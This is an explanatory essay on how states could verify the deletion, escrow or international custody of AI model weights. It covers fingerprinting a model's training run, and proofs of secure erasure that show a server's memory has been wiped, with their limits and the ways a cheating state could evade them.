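# Verifiable deletion, escrow and international custody of AI model weights

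## What would it mean to remove a finished AI model?

Verifiable deletion of an AI model means deleting it so that an outsider who distrusts the owner can check that it is gone. In escrow, the main alternative, the owner deposits the model, or the keys to it, with a third party under agreed rules for release. Escrow with a group of states or an international body is called international custody. Researchers study all three as part of how states could verify agreements on AI, but they have made little progress. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem".

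Suppose two rival states, A and B, have signed an agreement that forbids training runs above a certain size, much like the one proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A then discovers that B has completed a forbidden run, which took several months in a large data centre. B admits this and offers to remove the model, which it has neither published nor shared. A would like to accept, because its other options (sanctions, sabotage or a forbidden run of its own) are all worse. But A suspects that B will delete one copy in front of the inspectors and keep another. What could B do to give A good reason to believe the model is gone, or at least out of B's control?

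### The thing to be removed

A modern AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. When someone types a question, a program turns the text into numbers, multiplies and adds them with the weights, layer after layer, and converts the result back into text. The weights start out random. During training, a program has the model predict the next piece of some text, compares the prediction with what really came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the predictions become good, the developer stops training, and the weights stay as they are.

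Running the model requires only its weights and its code, a fairly short program that sets the order of the multiplications. The model would still work if B dismissed the engineers, sold the chips and destroyed the training data.

Running a model also takes far less hardware than training one. The French developer Mistral trained its Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion weights, on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. To run it, one server with eight of those chips is enough, according to NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*. For the largest models Barnett gives a wider gap: 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training, and only a few for running. This matters a lot to A. It could notice the training run because a huge building drew power for months, and whoever already has the weights can do without the building. (One server can only do so much work. If B wanted thousands of copies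 running at once, it would need a large facility again.)

By the time A finds out, there is also more than one copy. Chips fail during a run that lasts months, so the training program saves the weights at intervals, usually along with other data it needs to resume. These saved copies are called checkpoints, and one from late in the run may be nearly as good as the finished model. Barnett points out that training also spreads many working copies of the weights across different chips at once. Even if B acts in good faith, it could have trouble finding every copy its engineers made.

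A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a single ordinary drive. Models of that size are now in circulation, including one that Mistral released in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*; "parameters" means roughly the same as "weights"). File size also depends on how precisely developers store each weight. Mistral Large 3, for example, comes in versions that use two bytes, one byte or about half a byte per weight, which take up very roughly 1,350, 675 and 340 gigabytes.

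A larger example is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has 2.8 trillion weights, and when Moonshot released them in July 2026, it was the largest model that anyone could download and run on their own machines (Leung, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*). The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), or about four and a half bits per weight. It would fit on a fingernail-sized two-terabyte microSD card, which Sandisk sells for $569.99, according to *Massive 8TB SD cards are set to ship 'shortly'* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Memory cards are slow, but not slow enough to help A. The same article gives a theoretical top speed of 104 megabytes a second for Sandisk's coming four-terabyte card, which would transfer a terabyte in about two hours and forty minutes.

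### Why a copy leaves no gap

If B ships a tonne of uranium abroad, it has a tonne less, and inspectors can weigh what remains and compare it with the records. Similarly, a missile that B has cut into pieces can't also be standing in a silo. Copying a file, however, leaves the original unchanged, because the computer only reads it, and the copy works exactly as well.

According to SecurityWeek, a skilled intruder can copy the weights without altering the original file, and the owner may never find out. B could do this much more easily than a thief, since it owns the building. Barnett expects a developer to be able to extract weights from secure hardware much more easily than any outsider. Even tamper-proof logs of the whole training run might not rule out a hidden copy, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct weights from side channels, which are physical traces such as a chip's power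 use.

Another difference is that inspectors of weights lack one of their best tools, a known total to count against. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues in an Oxford-led group, observes that verification is easier when some key input exists in a known and finite quantity. Computing power roughly meets this condition. If A knows how many chips B has and can account for what most of them are doing, only the remainder could be doing something forbidden. Copies of weights have no known total, so A could watch B delete four hundred copies and still not know whether any remained.

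### Three claims in one offer

When B says that it will remove the model, it could be claiming any of the following:

- These machines no longer hold the model.
- No other copy exists.
- B cannot soon use the model or rebuild it.

People tend to run these together, and they need quite different evidence.

The claim about the machines is the easiest to verify, because it concerns a definite set of objects that B has declared and A's inspectors can visit and count. Checking a data centre with tens of thousands of chips and drives would be a lot of work, but inspectors could finish it.

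It is hard to prove that no other copy of a model exists. According to Harack and colleagues, showing that something exists is usually easy, but showing that it doesn't is usually hard. A state that wants to prove it has a nuclear weapon can detonate one, and B could prove in a minute that it has the model by running it. To prove that it has no hidden copy (one that it keeps and doesn't declare), B would need convincing evidence about every place in the country where a copy could be stored. Harack and colleagues write that credibly showing nobody has copied training data is "extremely difficult", and the same applies to weights because they are also data.

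Timing makes the problem worse, because the weights may have left B's data centre before A learns of the run and starts watching. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends confining a model's weights to a few physical locations from training onwards. The security would have to be very strong, and another party would have to be able to verify that it held even against insiders, which in A's case means the government of B. The paper also warns that security good enough to stop the most capable states could take many years to build. Confining the weights could therefore help with a future model whose developer accepted the arrangement in advance, but it does little about a run that B carried out in secret.

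A mainly cares whether B can use the model. Claims about copies matter mainly because they bear on that, but they don't settle it. B might keep a hidden copy but have nothing to run it on, if inspectors watched every suitable chip in the country. Or B might destroy every copy and then train the model again, since it still has the people, the code and the data.

A would have trouble relying on monitoring chips instead of files, because running the model takes so few chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set out six ways for states to check on each other's AI computing, designed for activities that use thousands of high-end chips for months. They say most of these methods weaken below that scale. A small deployment's power use could fall within the measurement error of power sensors, and so few people need to know about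 the deployment that whistleblowers and interviews may reveal nothing. They think that security features inside the chips, or devices that read the traffic between chips, might still detect it. But A would need those on every small cluster that B could use, including the ones A hasn't found.

Barnett is pessimistic mostly because of hidden copies. He argues that A could never confirm that B had deleted every copy, even if B had, and concludes that it would be far easier never to train such a model. That seems right, but it leaves open how much A could learn about B's declared machines, or about B's ability to use any copies it kept.

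### Prover and verifier

The literature on verification uses two terms from computer security. The prover is the state or company that claims to have removed the model, here B. The verifier is the state or agency that B has to convince, which could be A or an international inspectorate. "Prover" doesn't imply that the claim is true. Baker and colleagues say that a prover may try to fake compliance, and they want methods that work even against states determined to hide a violation. Harack and colleagues assume a covert adversary, cryptographers' term for someone who follows the rules only where breaking them would risk getting caught.

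Most of the obvious checks are worthless against such a prover. If an inspector asks one of B's machines for a list of its files, B's software produces the list, and B can have it leave out a folder. If the inspector brings her own software, it still has to read the drive through the drive's built-in controller, which B has had months to tamper with. Since B could have faked anything the machine displays, a useful test has to rest on something B can't control, such as the physical capacity of a memory chip, or a device that A has built or taken apart itself.

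An honest B should also want the strict version, even though it can sound like an insult. If a cheating state could pass the test, A learns almost nothing when B passes, and B will have given up its model without gaining any trust.

B has a legitimate reason not to give inspectors full access. The access that lets a verifier check compliance can also expose a state's secrets, a problem Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. The problem is unusually serious for model weights because an inspector who can read them can also copy them, which would leave two states with a forbidden model.

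### Four ways to remove a model

Four methods come up in this setting. None of them covers all three claims.

Wiping memory means overwriting whatever the declared machines hold. B can provide evidence of this with a proof of secure erasure, a test in which a device shows that its memory is full of the verifier's data, leaving no room for anything else. The proof supports the claim that these machines no longer hold the model, but it doesn't cover copies kept elsewhere, such as on a memory card.

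Key destruction applies when B has stored the weights in encrypted form. Destroying every copy of the key makes every encrypted copy of the weights unreadable, including any that the inspectors never find, so this method does help address whether another usable copy exists. But B might have kept the key or an unencrypted copy of the weights.

Hardware-bound weights can be used only inside particular devices. Baker and colleagues mention a version in which only chips with the right security features can decrypt the weights. This also addresses the worry about other copies by making them useless anywhere else, but only if B set it up before an unprotected copy got out.

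Escrow or international custody prevents B from using the model unless the custodian returns the weights, but only if B handed over everything it had.

B could combine several of these, and probably would, but strong evidence on one claim doesn't make up for weak evidence on another. Baker and colleagues note that a prover who wants to avoid detection will cheat wherever detection is least likely, so the overall chance of catching the prover is roughly the chance of catching it there. If A would find leftover weights on a declared machine 99% of the time, but on a hidden memory card only 5% of the time, B will use the memory card, and A's chance of catching B is about 5%.

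## How would inspectors know which files hold the model?

Every method of removal begins with B pointing at some files and telling A that they hold the forbidden model. A has no particular reason to believe this. B could offer a stand-in, such as a smaller model, a checkpoint from halfway through a training run, or the real model after extra training to make it worse. The inspectors would then supervise the destruction of the stand-in while B kept the forbidden model.

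A could run the offered model to see how capable it is, which would expose a crude substitute. But A has never used the real model and doesn't know how capable it was, so a mediocre result wouldn't prove much. Researchers have mostly worked instead on checking a file's history, to establish whether the weights came from a particular training run.

### Fingerprints

The basic tool is a hash, a short string that a standard program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share a hash, or to work back from the hash to the file. So if B sends A the hash of a checkpoint, A learns nothing useful about the weights, but B can't later pass off a different file as that checkpoint. Cryptographers call this a commitment.

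Take a toy model with four weights: 12, 53, 88 and 7. For a toy hash, start from zero and, for each weight in turn, multiply the running total by 31, add the weight and keep only the last two digits. The total goes 12, 25, 63, 60, so the hash is 60. If B changes the third weight from 88 to 89, the total goes 12, 25, 64, 91. The model would behave almost exactly as before, but its hash is now 91. (The toy has only a hundred possible hashes, so B could easily find another file that gives 60. SHA-256, a common real one, has about 10^77.)

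This sensitivity lets A check that B has brought the file it committed to, but it also makes hashes nearly useless for finding other copies. If inspectors searched every drive in the country for the model's hash, B could keep a copy from being found by changing one weight in a trillion.

### Replaying a stretch of training

B can hash a stand-in as easily as the real model, so a single hash says nothing about where the file came from. The commitments have to cover the whole run:

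1. Before training, B sends A hashes of the code, the settings, the starting weights and the training data in the order the run will use them.
2. During training, B saves checkpoints at regular intervals and sends A the hash of each. B keeps the files.
3. After the run, A picks a few stretches at random, each between two neighbouring checkpoints.
4. B loads those checkpoints, the code and the data onto a computer that both sides trust, which confirms that they match the hashes.
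5. The computer trains from the first checkpoint on the declared data, and checks that it ends up at the second.

Replayed training may not reproduce the saved weights exactly, because chips' rounding errors depend on the order in which they add numbers, so the test usually allows a small error. Replaying the whole run would take as much computing as the original. According to *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), re-training can serve as the ground truth for a suspicious stretch, but it takes so much computing that a verifier can do it for only a small subset.

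Checking a small subset will probably catch B if B has faked a lot. When B fakes a share *s* of the stretches and A checks *k* of them at random, B escapes with a probability of at most (1 − *s*)^*k*. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) calculate that 29 checks would catch 95% of runs in which a tenth of the training was fake. In their tests with ten checks per run, 31% to 49% of such runs went undetected, depending on the type of network. When three tenths of the training was fake, 2% to 4% of runs went undetected, and when half was fake, none did.

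Their networks had at most about 500,000 weights, while Mistral Large 3 has over a million times as many. They also simulated only one simple way to cheat, which was to skip some training and resubmit the last real checkpoint. Other researchers have already built forgeries that fool earlier versions of this test. The formula also assumes that B can't see A's choices until B has committed to the whole run. Otherwise, B could fake everything after the last check.

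Nguyen and colleagues point out another gap in their test, which matters more for deletion. The test doesn't require the stretches to lead to the model on offer, so B could commit to stretches from one run and submit a model from another. A could close this gap with little extra work by checking that each stretch ends with the same hash that the next one starts with, and that the final hash matches the offered file. Nguyen and colleagues haven't built this check yet. It would also reveal whether B had submitted an early checkpoint in place of the final model, because A would already hold the hashes of the later checkpoints.

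Even with a perfect chain of hashes, though, B could hide a model from inspectors. It could carry out two runs, a forbidden one in one hall and a modest one next door, and commit only to the modest one. Every hash would match and every replay would succeed because the record would be accurate, but it would be for the wrong model.

### Tying the record to the chips

To close that gap, A needs evidence from the chips that did the forbidden training. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to get it, and later designs build on the idea. Shavit wanted to catch forbidden training runs, but the same evidence would also identify models for deletion.

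In this design, the firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, freezes the chip at random moments, copies out whatever part of the weights is in memory, and stores a hash of that part where B can't alter it. The moments are random because B could swap in fake weights if it knew them in advance. B also has to keep a record of each training run, with the data, settings and checkpoints. When inspectors find a hash on a chip, B must produce a training record that leads to those weights. Governments also track chips from the factory to their owners, so that inspectors can draw a random sample and B can't hide a stockpile.

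In the two-hall case, a chip from the forbidden run would carry a hash that matches nothing in the modest run's record, and B would have to explain the mismatch. The inspectorate could be fairly small. Shavit estimated that, with ten million chips in the world, inspectors could check about 232,000 a year and have a 90% chance of catching a run of roughly 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. If each inspector checked a thousand chips a year, that would take 232 people. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

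However, the firmware has to be on the chips before the run starts, and many chips already in use lack the security features it needs. B might also forge a record. It could claim that a snapshot shows only the random starting weights, or report one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last ended. Requiring B to generate its starting weights from a short declared number, so that inspectors can check them, blocks both tricks. But B knows the true record, and might use more resources than the original run did to construct a false one.

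Scher and Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that "it may be impossible to know" that a given record is the only feasible one leading to the weights. That would be a serious problem if A wanted to learn what data B had used. It matters less for deletion, since two records that end at the same weights still identify the same file. But each chip holds only part of the weights, so B could try to build a stand-in that matches the part inspectors saw and differs elsewhere. Shavit thinks this would be about as hard as forging a whole record, but gives an intuition rather than a proof.

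### Two proposals from 2026

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic AI risk, Cankaya describes a system that states could add to existing chips. One rule it is meant to support is that developers commit all their checkpoints, and the training data between them, to an independent body without revealing them. In place of Shavit's firmware, the system uses devices that hash the data centre's network traffic.

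When A challenges part of the record, B feeds the matching data into isolated computers inside its own facility. These form at least three small clusters: one that B trusts, one that A trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each cluster repeats the work, and a result comes out only if they agree. The hardware that does the heavy computing never receives B's claimed answer, so it can't copy that answer.

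If B can't produce the data, or the data don't match the hash, B has failed. A replay that gives a different result is harder to interpret, because B may have lied or something may have broken. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on an investigation that would clearly determine whether the cause was error or malice, but doesn't specify its design. This is a serious gap, because a cheating B would blame a malfunction.

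B might also refuse to load its most valuable secret onto machines that A's side built. B could avoid this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about secret data without showing the data. Cankaya keeps it as a fallback until the technique matures, but Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang estimate in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away. They estimate six to ten years for purpose-built verification chips.

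In this scheme, B commits to the model's design, data and starting weights, and the chips hash intermediate results throughout the run. Later, A picks a training step and a random sample of entries from its results. B re-runs the step and proves that those entries follow from the values it committed to. If A samples 4,605 entries, the chance of missing an error that affects 1% of all the entries in the step's results is about 10^-20.

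Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the scheme to add 2% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million training run the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Proving one full step would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost around $14,000, while the smallest checks would each take 20 seconds and cost $12. About ten thousand small checks, several hundred medium ones and ten full steps would cost $326,000 in total.

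Most of these numbers are estimates. The researchers mainly measured how much training slows when it is made exactly repeatable, which was 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with seven billion weights. They also say that nobody has demonstrated a proof of this kind for backpropagation, the calculation that works out how to adjust each weight, even for a model with a million weights. If that turns out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the scheme. The scheme also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several sites, or models that use only some of their weights for each word, such as Kimi K2. With these problems unsolved, thirty-six months looks optimistic.

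More importantly for A, these designs, like confining the weights, do little about a secret run by B, because A has no hashes from that time. B could still hand over its record of the run, and A could replay parts of it and check whether the computing it describes fits the months of power use that revealed the run. This would expose a stand-in trained with far less compute, but probably not a checkpoint saved a week before the run ended.

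### What the inventory must cover

Suppose A is satisfied that it has identified the final weights. B will have other files that contain the model, or much of what makes it valuable, and the inventory has to list them too:

- **Intermediate checkpoints.** Verification itself adds to these. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would have B store the weights from every step in a rolling window. For a model of 405 billion weights, a hundred steps take up 81 terabytes. The evidence that identifies the model is therefore a hundred near-copies of it, which B must keep until A has finished checking and then remove as well.
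- **Optimizer state.** This is the part of a checkpoint that records recent adjustments, typically two extra numbers per weight. Shavit notes that replay may need it. It often includes a high-precision copy of the weights, so a file with this label can contain the whole model.
- **Compressed versions.** Lower-precision copies of the weights have different hashes and often work nearly as well.
- **Fine-tuned descendants.** B makes these by training the finished model a bit further, for example to write code.
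- **Smaller models trained on its outputs.** This is called distillation. The new model contains none of the original weights, but it can pick up some of the original's abilities, which may be enough for what B wants to do.

### Recognising a relative

B writes the inventory and could leave out relatives of the model or describe them as something else, so A also needs a way to recognise them, called a lineage test.

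If inspectors find an unexplained file of weights, they can compare its weights one by one with those of the forbidden model. A copy with one changed weight will match everywhere else, and in a compressed version each number will be close to the original. Fine-tuning also usually changes the weights only a little. Two models that started from different random weights won't match.

This works well if B hasn't tried to hide anything. But B can shuffle the units within each layer and rearrange their connections to match, which moves nearly every number without changing the model's answers. Inspectors could often undo a plain shuffle by matching up similar units, but B could combine the shuffle with other changes and further training.

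Comparing weights can't detect distillation, because the smaller model has weights of its own. Its answers may resemble the original's, but so may the answers of an unrelated model trained on similar text. Cankaya cites a more precise test of behaviour called DiFR, which replays a model's output and can check whether the model ran at the declared level of compression. That helps to confirm that B is running the model it declared, but A couldn't use it to find out whether some other model is descended from the original.

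Training records might work better. If every model needs a record that begins with checkable random weights, B can't present a fine-tuned descendant as a fresh model, because its true record begins with the parent's weights. A distilled model's record would include its training data, which inspectors could search for text generated by the forbidden model. But the records cover only training that inspectors know about, and both fine-tuning and distillation can take far less computing than the original run. Shavit says the 2023 design doesn't apply to small-scale training.

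A would also have to do most of this before B deletes anything. Afterwards, unless someone had kept a copy of the original, A would have only the hash to compare a suspicious file with, and the hash wouldn't match any of the relatives.

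## How can a machine prove that its memory has been wiped?

Once A and B agree on which machines hold the model, B can offer to wipe them and give A a proof of secure erasure. The proof relies on the physical capacity of the memory, which B's software can't change.

### Filling the memory with random numbers

In the simplest proof, a verifier sends the machine as much random data as its memory can hold, then asks for it back. If the machine returns the right data, it must have stored that data, which left no room for the model.

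The data has to be random because B could compress anything with a pattern. If A sent a trillion zeros, B could store just the number of zeros. Say the memory holds 1,000 bits and B keeps 10 of them for something else. The other 990 bits can be in 2^990 different states, but A could have sent any of 2^1,000 random messages, so B has at most a one in 1,024 chance of returning the right one. If B keeps 100 bits, its chance falls to about one in 10^30. Faster computers or better software wouldn't improve these odds.

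Perito and Tsudik introduced and named this test in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010). They wanted to clear malware out of cheap devices, such as the sensors that help run power and water networks. Their method overwrites everything, without looking for the malware, and then installs fresh software. That would also suit B, because A's inspectors never read the old contents and so can't copy the weights.

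Perito and Tsudik also let the device reply with a hash that depends on both the data and a key, which avoids sending everything twice. The key is the last part of the message the device receives, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025). The device therefore can't start hashing until all the data has arrived, which stops it from hashing and discarding the data as it arrives.

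The test assumes that A knows how much memory the device has, that nobody has modified the hardware, and that the device gets no outside help while the test runs. The device also needs a small read-only memory for the program that receives and returns the data. Perito and Tsudik remark that it would be easy to prove that this kind of software check can't work on modified hardware.

Those assumptions were reasonable for sensors, where the adversary is malware that the owner wants removed. Here the owner, B, is the adversary, and it can open its servers, solder in extra parts and run cables through the walls. A would have to establish by inspection what Perito and Tsudik could assume, and most of the difficulty in using their idea between states comes from this.

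### Sending a short seed instead

A sensor on a slow radio link takes a long time to receive enough data to fill its memory. Sending a short seed, which the device expands into as many random-looking numbers as it needs, would shorten the transfer but would not prove that the model was gone. B could keep only the seed, leave the model where it is, and compute any number A asked for on the spot.

*One-Time Computable Self-erasing Functions* (Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs, 2011) describes a function that takes almost all of a device's memory to compute. A device with its full memory free can compute it, but one with slightly less has almost no chance. The verifier sends a short random input, and the device returns a short output. Computing that output overwrites the device's memory.

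The drawback is speed. Gil-Pons and colleagues report that the computing time grows with the square of the memory, so a device with ten times the memory takes a hundred times as long. In 2014 Karvelas and Kiayias brought the growth down to nearly linear, but their proof guarantees the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory.

### Answering against the clock

Both of these early methods fail if the device can pass A's message to a bigger computer and relay the answer. Researchers used to assume that the device was isolated, for example because the verifier jammed every other radio nearby. In *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, Trujillo-Rasua (2019) objected that jamming doesn't fully work and may be illegal on some frequencies, and proposed timing the replies instead. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer that arrives quickly enough must come from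 nearby.

Trujillo-Rasua proved that some limit of this kind is necessary. No protocol works if the accomplice can be right next to the verifier, but a secure one exists if the accomplice has to stay some distance away, however small. The proof treats messages as abstract symbols, so it can't be used to calculate a cheat's chance of passing. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) also identified a flaw in the protocol. As the test goes on, a cheat can discard stored data that no later question could reach.

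Bursuc and colleagues then gave the first protocols that provide such odds even when the machine has an outside accomplice. In the slow part of the test, the machine fills its memory, with or without help. In the fast part, A asks for one randomly chosen block at a time and rejects any answer that is wrong or late. The accomplice can have unlimited computing power and can even send the machine new data between questions, but it can't receive a question and reply before the deadline.

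One of their protocols fills the machine's memory with random data from A, as in 2010. In the others, the machine uses a short seed and a graph to compute the data to fill its memory.

### How the graph works

The machine computes a long series of numbers called labels. Each label is a hash of its own position in the series and of certain earlier labels, called its parents:

*L(n) = H(n, L(p₁), …, L(pₖ))*

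Here *H* is the hash function, which A's seed fixes at the start, and *p₁* to *pₖ* are the parents of label *n*. A label with no parents is the hash of its position. The machine fills its memory with an agreed set of these labels, and A asks for some of them at random.

How long B takes to recover a discarded label depends on which labels are parents of which. In a plain chain, where each label's only parent is the one before it, B could store every second label and use the other half of the memory for the model. When A asked for a missing label, B would compute it from the label before it with a single hash, which takes a modern processor a few tens of nanoseconds. A needs a graph in which any discarded label takes a long time to recover, no matter which ones B discards.

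Bursuc and colleagues built a graph with this property, which they call depth-robustness. Say B should be storing μ labels but keeps only *R* of them. Then for at least μ − *R* of the labels that A might ask for, B has to work through a path of at least γ hashes to get the answer. Each hash on the path needs the result of the one before, so B can't speed things up by splitting the path between processors. If *q* is the number of hashes B can compute before the deadline, A's condition is

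*q* < γ

When that holds, B can't recover a discarded label in time.

To build such a graph, the machine computes many more labels than it keeps. Amodo Design, an engineering company that has tried the method on AI hardware, calls the extra labels scaffolding. The machine has to be able to overwrite the scaffolding as it goes, because A can't fill any space set aside for working. The graph from Bursuc and colleagues allows this with only a small, fixed amount of extra memory.

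As with spot checks on training, a cheating device that holds back a share *f* of its memory will pass *r* random questions with a probability of about (1 − *f*)^*r*. Bursuc and colleagues give the example of 6 kilobytes of malware on a device with 100 kilobytes of memory, where 112 questions reduce the chance of passing to one in a thousand.

The same arithmetic works for a one-terabyte model on a machine with 15 terabytes of storage. B passes each question with a probability of 14/15, so about a hundred questions are enough. Spreading the model across many machines doesn't help B. If B hides one gigabyte on each of a thousand such machines, it will almost certainly pass any single question, but A asks each machine a hundred questions, or 100,000 in total, and B's chance of passing them all is still about one in 800.

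These odds assume that a cheating B can compress and combine labels however it likes but never guesses, either when it uses the hash function or when it answers. Without that assumption, Bursuc and colleagues prove a weaker bound, in which each label of *w* bits in effect counts as only *w* − log₂ *m* − log₂ *q* bits, where *m* is the number of labels A might ask for. For 256-bit labels, with *m* and *q* both around 65,000, that is 224 bits. The bound then gives A no guarantee until B keeps more than an eighth of the memory, which is nearly two terabytes if the memory holds 15.

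The shortfall comes from extra information that the proof has to account for, and there may be no real attack that exploits it. Still, the version with random data from A does much better. It needs no assumption about hashes, and with 256-bit blocks its proof leaves only about 0.4% of the memory uncovered.

### Results on small devices

Gil-Pons and colleagues ran seven of these protocols on three cheap microcontrollers, erasing between 2 and 8 kilobytes over Bluetooth from about a metre away. Erasing the largest amount they tried on each device took between 1.3 and 31 seconds with the fastest hash function for each case. The best protocol depended on the speed of the processor and the connection, the size of the memory and the level of security.

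The 2011 protocol from Dziembowski and colleagues was the slowest in theory but among the quickest in practice, erasing 8 kilobytes in 1.9 seconds on one chip. This is no use to A, because the same chip would need roughly 900 million years to erase a terabyte if the time really grows with the square of the memory.

For the protocols from Bursuc and colleagues, the researchers used 71 questions, enough that a cheat who has erased less than 90% of the memory has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing. Guaranteeing 99% would take hundreds of questions, which they consider inefficient. It would be for a Bluetooth sensor, but in a data centre, where each question takes a millisecond, several hundred would take less than a second. A would need longer to work out the correct answers, but it can do that beforehand or while B's machines are still filling their memory.

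### Results on AI hardware

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*, published in 2026, describes an attempt to scale the graph method up to the servers that run AI models. The engineers started with a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer the size of a credit card, and an attached solid-state drive. They wiped more than 1,900 of the computer's roughly 2,000 megabytes of working memory and the entire drive, though slowly.

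An operating system normally hides the physical memory from programs and may move some of their data to disk without notifying them, so a program can seem to have filled the memory when it hasn't. The engineers therefore built the wiping program into the core of a stripped-down version of Linux. The machine crashed when the program overwrote something that Linux needed, so the hardest part was deciding which memory to leave alone.

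Next they tested a server with Nvidia's H200 chips. Filling 130 GiB of memory (about 140 gigabytes) takes 4.4 billion labels of 32 bytes each. With a single graph, the processor would have to compute 9.1 trillion labels, or about 2,084 for each one it keeps. At the measured speed of 40.9 million hashes a second, that would take about 61 hours.

The solution was to divide the memory into chunks and give each chunk its own graph. Smaller graphs need less scaffolding per label, and the processor can work on 32 chunks at once. But the chunks can't be too small, because γ, which in this design equals the number of labels the graph stores, must exceed the number of hashes the processor can compute in the time allowed for an answer. Amodo Design allowed one millisecond, enough for *q* = 40,900 hashes. γ must also be a power of two, so the smallest safe value is 65,536, which makes each chunk two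 mebibytes. The scaffolding per label grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the graph's size, so chunks this small cut the hashing by a factor of about four. Splitting the remaining work across 32 threads should reduce the time from 61 hours to roughly half an hour.

The engineers used a different hash function for the memory attached to the AI chips, with γ at 32,768. Each function runs fast on one kind of chip and slowly on the other, so B can't easily use its AI chips to recompute the main processor's labels, or the reverse. From these tests, Amodo Design estimates that wiping one compute tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system, leaving out the disks, would take 2,565 seconds, or 43 minutes. (This is a corrected figure. The first version of the results left out part of the security requirement.)

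The safety margin is thinner than I would expect a rival state to accept.

B could break the condition with a processor 60% faster at this one hash function, since 65,536 is only 1.6 times 40,900, and a state could have a chip made for the purpose. Raising γ would widen the margin, and by the same scaling rule, a sixteenfold increase would add only about 56% to the hashing. A could also shorten the deadline, since reading from working memory takes about 100 nanoseconds and fast network switches add only microseconds.

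Disks are much slower. The engineers filled a one-terabyte drive with an advertised writing speed of 4,000 megabytes a second. It held that speed for about the first 12 GiB, then dropped to between 70 and 180 MiB a second. Filling the whole drive took about an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk could take over 24 hours. Writing to several drives in parallel might shorten this, but Amodo Design hasn't tested it yet.

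A day is a long time for Amodo Design's purpose, which is to wipe working data centres repeatedly so that they can't build up undeclared work, but it matters little for a single deletion. The day needed for the disks also weakens the case for the graph method. Amodo Design chose that method partly because sending random data to a whole rack, about 500 terabytes over a 400-gigabit link, would take two to three hours. If the disks need a day anyway, A loses little by sending the random data and gets the stronger proof.

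### Memory that the test can't reach

Some memory always goes unwiped, because the wiping program has to run somewhere and, as Bursuc and colleagues note, can't overwrite itself. Drivers and keys also take up space. Amodo Design thinks a minimal version of Linux should bring the unwiped total below 1 GiB, but lists this as future work.

Commentators have drawn a much larger figure from the same experiments, putting the unwiped storage in a full rack at more than 100 terabytes. The smaller figure covers the space that the operating system and drivers occupy, while the larger one appears to count spare flash memory inside the drives. A solid-state drive contains more flash than its labeled capacity, and its built-in controller uses the extra to replace worn-out blocks. The server can't normally address this space, but B could rewrite the controller's software to store data there.

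If the larger figure is right, one rack could pass the test and still hold a hundred copies of a one-terabyte model. The smaller figure may not be safe either. If it applies to each tray, a thousand trays would together have about a terabyte of leftover space, and a large data centre has thousands of trays.

Working memory is simple to clear because it loses its contents soon after the power goes off. Once the test is over, inspectors could have B shut everything down and check for hidden batteries. Drives and firmware chips are the main problem because they keep their contents without power. A would probably do best to have B remove and destroy the drives, which would still leave B with its expensive AI chips. Gil-Pons and colleagues also point out that these protocols don't aim to stop a forensic laboratory from recovering overwritten data, which is a matter for ordinary sanitisation standards.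 Destroying the drives would deal with that limit too.

### Why everything has to be full at once

If A tested B's machines one by one, B could keep the model on the second machine while A tested the first, then move it to the first before A tested the second. The same trick works between two disks in one server. So every memory and disk has to be full at once, and A has to query them all in an unpredictable order. Each machine also needs different data, or one machine could answer the queries sent to the rest.

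When A does this, it no longer matters much whether the machines help each other, because A can treat the whole data centre as a single device with one very large memory. If A's data fills all of that memory, the model isn't in it, however B moves data between machines. Any memory that A hasn't counted would invalidate the test if it could supply answers before the deadline.

That memory could be inside the building. B could hide a two-terabyte memory card in one of ten thousand servers. Testing the declared memory would never reveal it, and opening a hundred servers at random would find it only 1% of the time. Inspecting every server more closely would help, but inspection has limits. Cankaya proposes a verification system that includes memory wiping as a supporting defence. Inspectors check that devices are wired and installed correctly, but even after inspection, the relying side doesn't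 trust any chip it didn't make itself.

B could also use memory outside the tested area. The one-millisecond deadline in Amodo Design's calculations is short enough to stop B from recomputing labels. But in a millisecond a signal can travel through 100 kilometres of optical fibre and back, so a server in the next building could easily answer in time. A could set a much tighter deadline, but it would be safer to cut every cable that leaves the tested area and put guards on the doors.

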